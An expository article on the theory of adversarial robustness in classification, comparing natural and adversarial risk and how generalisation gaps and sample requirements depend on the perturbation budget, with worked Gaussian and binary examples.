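# Adversarial risk and natural risk: how the generalisation gap depends on the perturbation budget

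## Natural risk, adversarial risk and the gaps between them

In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, an image-recognition network can mislabel an altered photograph as an ostrich even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. A classifier's natural risk is its expected error on ordinary inputs. Its adversarial risk is its expected error when an adversary can shift each input to the worst point within a fixed distance ε, called the perturbation budget.

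Natural risk and adversarial risk are both expectations over a data distribution that a learner sees only through a finite training sample. A classifier tends to do better on that sample than on new data, and with an adversary present the shortfall can become very large. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, that fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of the attacked test images right. Theorems differ on whether, and how fast, the shortfall grows with ε. Some upper bounds grow in proportion to ε, some grow with its logarithm, and one does not grow at all. These differences are partly real and partly due to the word "gap", which researchers use for several different quantities.

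### Perturbations, norms and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the shortest perturbation r for which the network assigned that label to x + r. They found a visually negligible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. The direction of a perturbation matters much more than its length, which is why the theory considers worst-case perturbations.

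Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it. Most later researchers instead limit the perturbation's size to ε and search for the one that increases the loss most. The points within ε of the input x form a ball, whose shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary Euclidean distance and gives a round ball. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so its ball is a cube, and every pixel may change by up to ε at once.

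*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for preferring ℓ∞ on images. An 8-bit image cannot record brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a change in which every pixel moves by less than that. The paper also showed why such changes can still matter. If a linear classifier has n weights of average magnitude m, an adversary who moves each input coordinate by ε, in the direction of the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels.

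Budgets in different norms are not comparable. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies at Euclidean distance ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to about 1.74. Neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the Euclidean ball models what people can see. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the norm ball only as a threat model, which is useful because it makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

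### The two risks, and why one of them can only rise

Let f be a classifier, let (x, y) be a random input with its label, and let ℓ be a loss function. The natural and adversarial risks are

R_0(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

R_ε(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ].

With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R_ε(f) is the probability that the ball around a random input contains at least one point that f labels wrongly. The correct label stays the same wherever the adversary moves the input. Replacing the expectation with an average over n training examples gives the natural and adversarial training risks, R̂_0(f) and R̂_ε(f).

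For a fixed classifier, R_ε cannot fall as ε rises, because the larger ball contains every perturbation available in the smaller one. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) states this as a lemma for any nested pair of neighbourhoods, and shows that the lowest risk achievable within a set of classifiers also cannot fall as the neighbourhood grows. The same argument applies to the training average R̂_ε. It does not determine whether the difference between R_ε and R̂_ε grows or shrinks, because either may rise faster.

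### Four quantities under one name

The *robust generalisation gap* is R_ε(f) − R̂_ε(f), for the same classifier and the same ε. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and generalisation theorems bound this gap. At ε = 0 it reduces to the natural generalisation gap.

*Boundary risk* is R_ε(f) − R_0(f). Both risks are taken over the same population, so the definition involves no training sample. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) identify boundary risk as the probability that f classifies an input correctly but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

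*Excess adversarial risk* is R_ε(f) minus the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach at that ε. Sample-size theorems often consider only classifiers in the hypothesis class, the set from which the learner chooses, when defining this minimum. Cullina and colleagues' definition of learnability requires that, with enough examples, the excess drop below any chosen accuracy target ξ with high probability.

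Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, subtract the lowest possible *natural* risk instead, so their excess risk also includes the unavoidable risk added by the attack. They proved that, in the worst case over a broad family of smooth distributions, this excess is within constant factors of the sum of two terms. One term falls as the sample size n grows, regardless of ε. The other rises with ε, and more data cannot reduce it because it does not depend on n. This second term is linear in ε for well-behaved distributions and a fractional power of ε where label probabilities are rough or often close to one half.

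The last gap is the *difference in clean accuracy*, meaning accuracy on unperturbed inputs, between a classifier trained in the standard way and one trained against an adversary. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, measure it in loss and call it the "cross generalization gap", although it compares two classifiers on the same test distribution. It can be large. In *SORA* (2026), clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 88% to 68% as the training radius rose from 4/255 to 16/255.

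A simple identity connects the robust generalisation gap to boundary risk. Write B_ε for boundary risk and B̂_ε for its training average. Splitting both adversarial risks into a natural part and a boundary part gives

R_ε − R̂_ε = (R_0 − R̂_0) + (B_ε − B̂_ε).

For a fixed classifier, the budget affects only the last bracket. Increasing ε widens the gap when it brings test inputs within reach of the boundary faster than training inputs. This is plausible when training has pushed the boundary away from the training points in particular. But a large boundary risk does not widen the gap if the training points are as close to the boundary as the test points.

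Growth in one of these quantities is weak evidence of growth in the others. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an extreme case in which inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has natural error 0 and adversarial error 1, since every point lies within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and adversarial error of one half, which is the best possible adversarial risk here. A learner that minimises adversarial risk therefore loses 50 percentage points of natural accuracy, while its boundary risk and excess adversarial risk are both zero. Its generalisation gap is only the chance difference between the class shares in the sample and in the population.

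Chen and colleagues study linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with a loss equal to minus the signed score. They prove that when ε exceeds every coordinate of the class mean, the difference in clean loss grows with every added training example. In the same setting, the robust generalisation gap shrinks towards zero. An ℓ∞ adversary adds the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, to the loss of every training and test point, so this amount cancels from the gap. This leaves only the error in the sample mean, which shrinks with more data.

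### A one-dimensional example with nothing to learn

Take two equally common classes on a line, both Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, one with mean +1 and the other with mean −1. Let the classifier be sign(x), which answers +1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. An input from the +1 class goes wrong under attack exactly when it lies below ε, because the adversary can then push it across zero. The point ε is 1 − ε below the class mean, or 2(1 − ε) standard deviations. By symmetry the other class behaves the same way, so

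R_ε = Φ(−2(1 − ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The adversarial risk is 2.3% at ε = 0, 6.7% at 0.25 and 15.9% at 0.5.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that for two balanced Gaussian classes, the ordinary optimal classifier also minimises adversarial risk as long as ε is smaller than the distance from each class mean to the midpoint. (They set the standard deviation to 1, so in their units the mean used here becomes 2 and every budget doubles.) The lowest adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk for two classes whose means have each moved ε closer to the midpoint. Neither a deep network nor unlimited data would lower this minimum.

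Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, reach the same minimum by pairing points from the two classes whose ε-balls overlap. The adversary can move both points in a pair to a common location, where any classifier gets at most one of them right. The minimum adversarial risk is half the largest share of each class that can be paired this way. In the example, at ε = 0.5, that share is 31.7%, which gives the 15.9% already found.

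The rise from 2.3% to 15.9% is thus all boundary risk. Excess adversarial risk and the difference in clean accuracy are zero, because sign(x) minimises both natural and adversarial risk. The expected robust generalisation gap is also zero, because sign(x) was not fitted to a sample, so its average error on a random sample has expectation exactly R_ε. With 1,000 examples, this average error has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points at ε = 0 and 1.2 at ε = 0.5.

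Suppose the threshold is learned from data, and an unlucky sample puts it at 0.1 instead of 0. The last column of the table gives the resulting excess adversarial risk.

| Budget ε | Adversarial risk of sign(x) | Boundary risk of sign(x) | Excess adversarial risk with threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.22 points |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 0.39 points |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 13.6 points | 0.48 points |
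| 0.75 | 30.9% | 28.6 points | 0.35 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 47.7 points | 0 |

The same small classifier error produces more than twice as much excess adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 0, because the attack moves a denser part of each class to the boundary. Beyond ε = 0.5 the excess risk falls, and it reaches zero at ε = 1 because the best available classifier is then no better than a coin toss. Even in this example, excess adversarial risk does not always increase with the budget.

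On real images, Bhagoji and colleagues saw only the rising part. They computed the minimum loss for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and compared it with the loss of the best robustly trained networks of the time. The difference widened as the budget grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. This result concerns excess risk, and we cannot infer the generalisation gap from it.

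### Why the robust generalisation gap cannot grow for ever

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can turn any image into any other. A non-constant classifier uses at least two labels, so the adversary can always change an image into one that receives a label other than the original's correct label. Adversarial error is then 100% on both the training set and new data, and the gap is zero. A constant classifier gives every image the same label, so its gap does not depend on ε.

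The perturbation budget limits the generalisation gap well before ε = 1. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so under attack it can be correct only on inputs from that class. With ten equally common classes, adversarial accuracy is at most 10% on both training and test data, so the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points.

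Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so no finite budget is enough to fool a classifier on every input, but adversarial risk still approaches the same limit as the budget grows. In the one-dimensional example, sign(x) has an adversarial risk of 84.1% at ε = 1.5 and 97.7% at ε = 2, both worse than always giving the same answer.

As ε grows, the gap for a fixed non-constant classifier on bounded inputs therefore starts at its natural value and ends at zero. If it rises in between, it must fall again. An upper bound that grows in proportion to ε may still be correct, but for the 0–1 loss it is uninformative once it exceeds 1. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that for convolutional networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the difference between training and test accuracy was in many cases a concave function of ε. This is consistent with a gap whose growth slows, but it does not establish where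 the decline begins.

A lower bound from More and colleagues shows the same pressure from below. They consider predictors trained with squared error on noisy labels, where the output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. If the noise has variance σ², no predictor can have a population loss below σ², so a training loss under that level means that the predictor has fitted noise. The robust generalisation gap is then at least

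σ² − (√R̂_0 + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, a clean training loss of 0.04 and L = 1, the guaranteed minimum gap is 0.21 at ε = 0, 0.16 at ε = 0.1 and zero at ε = 0.3. This minimum shrinks as ε grows because the attack raises the training loss. The actual gap may be larger at any ε.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training chooses the classifier that minimises R̂_ε, the average worst-case loss around the training inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

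Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search. Starting from a random point in the ball, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns the result to the ball if it falls outside. After several repetitions, the training procedure updates the weights on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary example. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues instead takes a single step of the full size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted the PGD search from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient-based methods would rarely find perturbations with a much higher loss.

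A PGD evaluation provides evidence, not proof, because the bad point PGD finds need not be the worst one. The adversarial risk it measures is therefore a lower estimate of R_ε. The training radius may also differ from the test radius, in which case training minimised a different quantity from the one the evaluation measures.

### Uniform convergence

For a classifier fixed in advance, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, puts the two within 1.4 percentage points of each other with 95% confidence when n = 10,000. But a learner picks a trained classifier because it did well on this same sample, so its training error is likely to be lower than its risk.

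Uniform convergence deals with this by bounding the gap for every classifier in the hypothesis class at once. Whichever one the learner picks, the bound already covers it. The price depends on the size of the class. For N classifiers and 0–1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

With a million classifiers and the same 10,000 examples, the guarantee loosens from 1.4 percentage points to 3.0. For a finite class, the bound is the same at every perturbation budget ε, because each classifier under attack still has one loss between 0 and 1 on each example, and N classifiers still make N loss functions.

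Neural networks and linear classifiers form infinite classes, which need another measure of size. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use Rademacher complexity. Attach a random +1 or −1 to each training example, and find the function in the class whose losses correlate best with those signs. The average of that best correlation, over many draws of the signs, is the complexity. A class that can match random signs well can also fit noise well. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

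R_ε(f) ≤ R̂_ε(f) + 2ℜ_ε + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where ℜ_ε is the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial losses. The final term has no ε in it, so any dependence on the budget has to come through ℜ_ε. Up to constants, Yin and colleagues note, this complexity matches the largest gap in the class, so the measure is a fair one for the class as a whole. The classifier that training actually selects may sit far below that maximum, and a bound that rises with ε is compatible with a measured gap that stays flat.

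## How many samples two Gaussian classes require as the budget grows

A bound that covers every data distribution can be far too pessimistic for a particular one. Schmidt and colleagues instead studied two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, and asked how many training examples a learner needs with and without an adversary. One example is enough without an adversary, but the number needed to withstand one grows roughly with the square of ε and the square root of d.

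### The model and its theorems

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where g is standard Gaussian noise and θ is an unknown vector of Euclidean length √d. The class means are therefore θ and −θ, and a typical coordinate of θ has size 1. The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), much larger than 1 when d is large. A single coordinate is then almost useless for finding the label, and a classifier succeeds only by adding up weak evidence from many coordinates. The adversary may move every coordinate by up to ε, so a budget near 1 would wipe out the evidence in a typical coordinate.

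The learner in the upper bounds multiplies each training input by its label, averages the products to get a weight vector w, and labels a new input x by the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. Each product equals θ plus noise, so w is an estimate of θ.

| Result | Number of examples | Range of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error at most 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error at most 1% | 1 | up to ¼d^(−1/4) |
| Robust error at most 1% | order ε²√d | from ¼d^(−1/4) to ¼ |
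| Robust error close to one half for every algorithm | at most order ε²√d / log d | any ε ≥ 0 |

The 1% guarantees hold with high probability, provided σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The lower bound in the last row applies to every learning algorithm, even with unlimited computing power. For it, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian, which gives it a length close to √d, and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). The expected robust error is then at least ½(1 − 1/d), barely below the ½ that comes from always predicting the same class.

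The upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of log d. At a fixed budget, a problem with 100 times as many coordinates requires about 10 times as many examples, while the natural problem still requires only one. Doubling the budget at a fixed d roughly quadruples the number of examples required.

### Why sampling noise helps the adversary

For a linear rule, robust error has an exact formula. The score y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the classifier is right. Without an attack it is Gaussian, with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

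R_ε(w) = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − ⟨w, θ⟩) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

At ε = 0 the term with ‖w‖₁ disappears, so natural error does not depend on it.

An average over n examples equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. In ⟨w, θ⟩ the positive and negative noise terms largely cancel, and the sum stays close to d. In ‖w‖₁ they cannot cancel, because every coordinate enters with its absolute value. When the noise is much larger than the coordinates of θ, ‖w‖₁ is about √(2/π) · dσ/√n. The attack cancels the mean score when ε times this quantity equals d, which happens at

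n ≈ (2/π) ε²σ².

Since σ² is of order √d, the break-even sample size is of order ε²√d. The budget is squared because averaging n examples reduces the noise in w only as 1/√n. If the budget doubles, the adversary is harmless only if the noise is halved, which takes four times as many examples.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion by expanding the attacked score into separate terms. The signal contributes d, and the product of the perturbation and the noise in w, of size εdσ/√n, is the term that outgrows it in high dimensions. This term requires both an adversary and sampling noise, so neither alone accounts for the extra examples.

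### A worked example in 10,000 dimensions

Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of θ equal 1, and let σ = 5, which is half of d^(1/4). The learner sees one example and sets w = yx, so each weight is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The quantities in the formula are then close to the following values:

- ⟨w, θ⟩ is 10,000.
- ‖w‖₂ is √(10,000 × 26), or 510, so the score has a standard deviation of 2,550.
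- ‖w‖₁ is 40,700, because the mean absolute value of such a weight is 4.07.

Natural error is Φ(−10,000/2,550) = Φ(−3.92), about 0.004%. With ε = 0.25, the adversary subtracts 0.25 × 40,700, or about 10,170, from a mean score of 10,000, which raises the error to Φ(0.07), about 53%. The table gives results for other budgets and for averages of 4 and 25 examples, calculated the same way. "≈ 0" means an error below 0.0001%.

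| Budget ε | Robust error, n = 1 | Robust error, n = 4 | Robust error, n = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.001% | ≈ 0 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 0.03% | ≈ 0 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 71% | ≈ 0 |
| 0.75 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.9% |

A different random example would change the first column a little. The value of ⟨w, θ⟩ varies by about 500 between draws, so the error at ε = 0.25 usually falls between 45% and 60%.

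A classifier that used θ as its weight vector would have a robust error of Φ(−20(1 − ε)), which is negligible at every budget in the table. Nearly all the error in the table is therefore excess adversarial risk, which more examples remove. The averaging rule needs one example at ε = 0.1, three at 0.25 and ten at 0.5 to bring robust error down to 1%. The increase from three to ten is slightly less than the factor of four in the theorem, partly because sample sizes are whole numbers.

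Robust training error is zero throughout the table. With n = 1, the training example's own score is ‖x‖₂², about 260,000, and an adversary with ε = 0.5 can subtract only about 20,000. About 250,000 of the score comes from the noise in x multiplied by itself, since w contains the same noise. A new example has different noise, so its score lacks this contribution. The robust generalisation gap for this classifier therefore equals the error in the n = 1 column, which rises from 0.004 percentage points to almost 100 as ε goes from 0 to 0.5. The gap stays there until ε reaches about 6.4, when the adversary can flip the training example's predicted label too and the gap falls to zero.

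Sampling noise would also help a Euclidean adversary. The distance from a class mean to the decision boundary is 100 for the classifier with weights θ and 19.6 for the one trained on a single example. This shorter distance barely raises natural error, because 19.6 is still almost four standard deviations of the noise.

The theorems establish a rate of growth, but their constants are much too loose for a problem of this size, and the exact formula for R_ε(w) is a better guide to actual numbers. The detailed version of the upper bound requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, or 0.31 here, and at ε = 0.25 it prescribes 64ε²√d = 400 examples. By the exact formula, one example is ample at σ = 0.31. The explicit lower bound applies when n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), with a natural logarithm. At σ = 5 and ε = 0.25 this limit is 0.02, so the bound does not rule out learning from one example. If σ stays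 at half of d^(1/4), the bound rules that out only once d reaches about 88 million.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

No other learning method can leave much less noise in its weights than averaging does. The proof of the lower bound shows this by considering what can be learned about θ from n examples.

Given the training examples, θ has a Gaussian posterior whose mean m is the sample average shrunk towards zero. To a learner who has seen only these examples, a new positive example is therefore Gaussian with mean m, and a new negative one is Gaussian with mean −m and the same covariance. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can achieve accuracy above one half.

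The typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(σ² + n)), or about √n/σ when n is small compared with σ². The largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as large. All of them stay below ε only if n is less than roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which explains the logarithm in the theorem.

The adversary in this proof uses one perturbation for each class and does not look at the classifier, so the same perturbation works on every new example in that class and against every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the fact that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool another. They add that the bound still holds if the adversary cannot change individual inputs and can only shift the class means by up to ε per coordinate.

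The adversary does not need to erase m completely. It can set the small coordinates of m to zero and shrink the large ones by ε, which leaves two classes that overlap without coinciding. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the resulting error exactly, for every n, and identified the best learner. In the ℓ∞ case, this learner gives each coordinate with |m_i| above ε a weight proportional to |m_i| − ε, with the sign of m_i. It gives no weight to coordinates with |m_i| below ε, which the adversary could erase.

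With d = 10,000, σ = 5, one training example and a Gaussian θ, their formula gives a lowest expected robust error of between 13% and 14% at ε = 0.25, compared with 53% for plain averaging. At ε = 0.5, the figures are about 43% and nearly 100%. Much of the error in the n = 1 column therefore comes from the averaging rule, which ignores the budget. But even the best possible learner goes from making almost no errors to doing little better than guessing as ε rises to 0.5.

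The exact formula also settles whether the rate includes a logarithmic factor. For fixed ε and growing d, the number of samples required is of order ε²√d / log d, the lower of the two rates. Plain averaging needs more samples because it keeps weight on coordinates that are mostly noise.

An algorithm with correct prior knowledge of θ could succeed with fewer examples than the lower bound, because the bound averages over all directions of θ. Schmidt and colleagues mention network architecture as one source of such knowledge. They also allow that the noise level in real images may be much lower than in the model.

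The extra examples need no labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that unlabelled examples can replace most of the labelled ones. In the worked example, the classifier trained on one labelled point mislabels about 0.004% of new points, so it would label 24 more points all correctly about 99.9% of the time. Averaging all 25 points then gives the robust errors in the last column of the table, though only one point came with a label.

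### Excess risk when examples are plentiful

The theorems so far concern samples much smaller than d. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, studied the opposite case, in which n is large and the question is how fast excess adversarial risk falls towards zero. Their answer depends on a quantity they call the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

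r = (2/σ) · min ‖θ − z‖₂ over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖z‖ is the adversary's norm. (This is the version for noise of equal size in every direction, while their theorem allows any covariance.) In words, the adversary pushes the two class means as close together as the budget permits, and r is the remaining distance between them in units of the noise. The lowest achievable robust error is Φ(−r/2). As ε grows, r falls.

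Dan and colleagues proved that excess adversarial risk is of order

exp(−r²/8) · d/n.

A computable estimator achieves this rate, and no estimator can improve on it for all distributions with the same r, apart from lower-order terms in r. The estimator computes the sample mean and covariance, solves for the adversary's best shift z as if these estimates were exact, and builds the optimal classifier for the shifted classes.

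For the one-dimensional classes described earlier, with means ±1 and standard deviation 0.5, r is 4 without an adversary and 2 at ε = 0.5. The exponential factor rises from exp(−2) = 0.135 to exp(−0.5) = 0.607, so a learner facing the adversary needs about 4.5 times as many examples to reach the same excess risk, ignoring lower-order factors. The excess risk falls as 1/n in both cases.

For classes that are far apart, the factor can be very large. With σ = 1 and a Euclidean adversary, r is 2(‖θ‖₂ − ε), and the exponential factor is exp(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2) times as large as in the natural problem. If ε is at most of order 1/‖θ‖₂, the adversary increases it by only a constant factor. Larger budgets can increase it by a factor polynomial in d, or exponential in d if the means are at distance √d or more from the midpoint. These ratios can be misleading because they compare two very small numbers. With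 ‖θ‖₂ = 10 and ε = 1, the exponential factor grows more than 13,000-fold, but only from about 2 × 10⁻²² to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The lower bound holds because the adversary can shift every example of a class by the same vector z. A classifier's robust error on the original classes is therefore at least its natural error on the shifted classes. This makes learning robustly with budget ε at least as hard as ordinary learning on two classes separated by r, which becomes harder as the classes get closer. The theorem requires r to stay away from zero, where a classifier that always gives the same answer is already optimal.

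How quickly r falls depends on how θ is spread over the coordinates. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with σ = 1 and a mean vector of length 6. In the first, every coordinate of the mean is 6/√d. In the second, one coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Without an adversary, the two problems are equally easy. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 6/√d can reduce every coordinate of the first mean to zero, so r is zero and no classifier has a robust error below one half. With d = 10,000, this budget is only 0.06. In the second problem it reduces the large coordinate from 6 to 5.94, and the lowest robust error is about one in a billion.

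When the coordinates of θ are unequal, plain averaging can also miss the best robust classifier, however much data is available. The average converges to θ, which gives the best classifier for natural error but not, in general, for robust error. In simulations with 50 coordinates and ε = 0.1, Dan and colleagues made the first coordinate of the mean larger than ε and set the other 49 equal to ε. The excess risk of averaging levelled off above zero, while that of their estimator kept falling. If the first coordinate is 1.1, for example, the limit of averaging has a robust error of 19.9%, while the best classifier, which uses only the first coordinate, has 15.9%. This problem does not arise in the worked example above, because all coordinates of θ are equal there.

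The rate d/n does not apply to that example at n = 1, because the estimator inverts a sample covariance matrix, which is possible only when n exceeds d. By then the excess risk is negligible, because at ε = 0.25, r is 30 and exp(−r²/8) is smaller than 10⁻⁴⁸. In the 10,000-dimensional problem, the budget matters for the first few dozen examples but hardly at all once n reaches 10,000.

### Binary coordinates and the effect of thresholding

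Schmidt and colleagues constructed a second model to show that a problem made of many weak coordinates does not always require many more samples under an ℓ∞ attack, as the Gaussian results and the formula for linear rules might suggest. In this model, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. The unknown vector θ also has entries ±1, and coordinate i equals yθ_i with probability ½ + τ and −yθ_i with probability ½ − τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example again gives a natural error below 1%.

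For linear classifiers, the budget raises the sample requirement as much as before. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when ε is below 3τ, any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least ½ − γ if n is at most of order ε²γ²d / log(d/γ). This bound contains d where the Gaussian bound contains √d, but linear rules work only for budgets of order τ, which is d^(−1/4) here, and at such budgets ε²d is of order √d. Above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples the learner has.

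With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.125, each coordinate agrees with yθ_i 62.5% of the time. A learner with one example sets w = yx. On a new example, the score has mean 625 and standard deviation 97, so the natural error is below one in a billion. Every weight is ±1, so ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, and an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can subtract 1,000 from the score, which raises the robust error to almost 100%. To bring the robust error below 1%, the learner must average yx over four examples at ε = 0.1 and about 20 at ε = 0.2.

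Suppose the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign and then applies the same w. An adversary with ε below 1 can shrink a coordinate of +1 or −1 but cannot change its sign, so taking signs restores the original input exactly and robust error equals natural error. One example is enough for every budget below 1, and the robust generalisation gap does not depend on ε in that range.

Thresholding works in the binary model because no coordinate lies near zero, where a small perturbation would change its sign. Gaussian coordinates can lie near zero. In the Gaussian example with one training point and ε = 0.25, roughly 4% of a new input's coordinates lie within 0.25 of zero, and the adversary can flip the sign of any of them, so taking signs would raise robust error from 53% to about 92%. The binary model is designed to resemble MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white,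 and Schmidt and colleagues found a similar benefit from thresholding in networks trained on those images.

Two distributions can therefore be equally easy to learn without an adversary but need quite different numbers of samples as the budget grows. The classifier also matters in the binary model, where a larger ε requires more samples only for linear rules. In the Gaussian model, a larger ε requires more samples whatever classifier is used.

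### A requirement that jumps instead of growing

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether an adversary could raise the sample requirement by more than a factor of √d on data for which a robust classifier exists. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed that one can, using a family of problems in which the increase is exponential in d.

The first d − 1 coordinates of an input are independent random signs. An arbitrary function, fixed in advance but unknown to the learner, assigns a label to each of the 2^(d−1) combinations. The last coordinate is +δ for a positive input and −δ for a negative one, where δ is small. Its sign is therefore a perfect classifier, and a learner designed to use it needs no training data.

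This classifier stays perfect as long as ε is below δ. Once ε reaches δ, the adversary can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner has to rely on the others. A classifier that looks up the label for the signs of the first d − 1 coordinates is still robust for every Euclidean budget below 1. But the learner can know the labels only of sign combinations that appeared in the training set. Averaged over all possible functions, the robust error of any algorithm is at least ½ − n/2^d. With 30 coordinates and a million examples, that bound is 49.9%.

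In this family, the number of samples required is zero when the budget ε is below δ, and exponential in d but independent of ε when ε is between δ and 1. So neither the ε² scaling in the Gaussian model nor the constant requirement in the thresholded binary model holds in general.

Prach and Lampert also showed that the number of samples required cannot be much worse than exponential in the dimension d when every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. If some classifier is perfectly robust to an ℓ∞ budget of δ, points from different classes are at least 2δ apart. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training point is then robust to a budget of δ/2 on any input within δ of that point. With 37⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, at least 99% of new inputs are this close to a training point on average. The number of examples falls as δ rises because assuming robustness to a larger budget also assumes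 that the classes are farther apart.

All the increases in this section are for distributions that need unusually few samples without an adversary. A guarantee that must hold for every distribution requires many more samples even without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that an adversary with any budget raises the number of samples needed for such a guarantee by at most a constant factor.

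## Bounds that count the ways a class can label the data

A guarantee that holds for every data distribution can depend only on the hypothesis class. The classical measure of a class is the number of label patterns it can produce on a finite set of points. Under attack, the corresponding measure is the number of error patterns. For linear classifiers, the resulting bound is the same at every finite ε. For other classes, it may grow with the logarithm of ε, jump at a particular budget, or become infinite as soon as ε is above zero.

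### Shattering and VC dimension

The earlier bound for a class of N classifiers, √(ln(2N/δ)/2n), is useless when N is infinite. But on n given inputs, even an infinite class produces at most 2^n different label patterns, and often far fewer. For example, a threshold classifier on a line labels points +1 to the right of some point and −1 to the left of it. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but they produce only n + 1 patterns on n points.

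A class *shatters* a set of points if its classifiers can produce every assignment of the labels +1 and −1 to those points. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the left point of a pair +1 and the right point −1. Halfspaces in the plane, which answer +1 on one side of a straight line, shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Halfspaces in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

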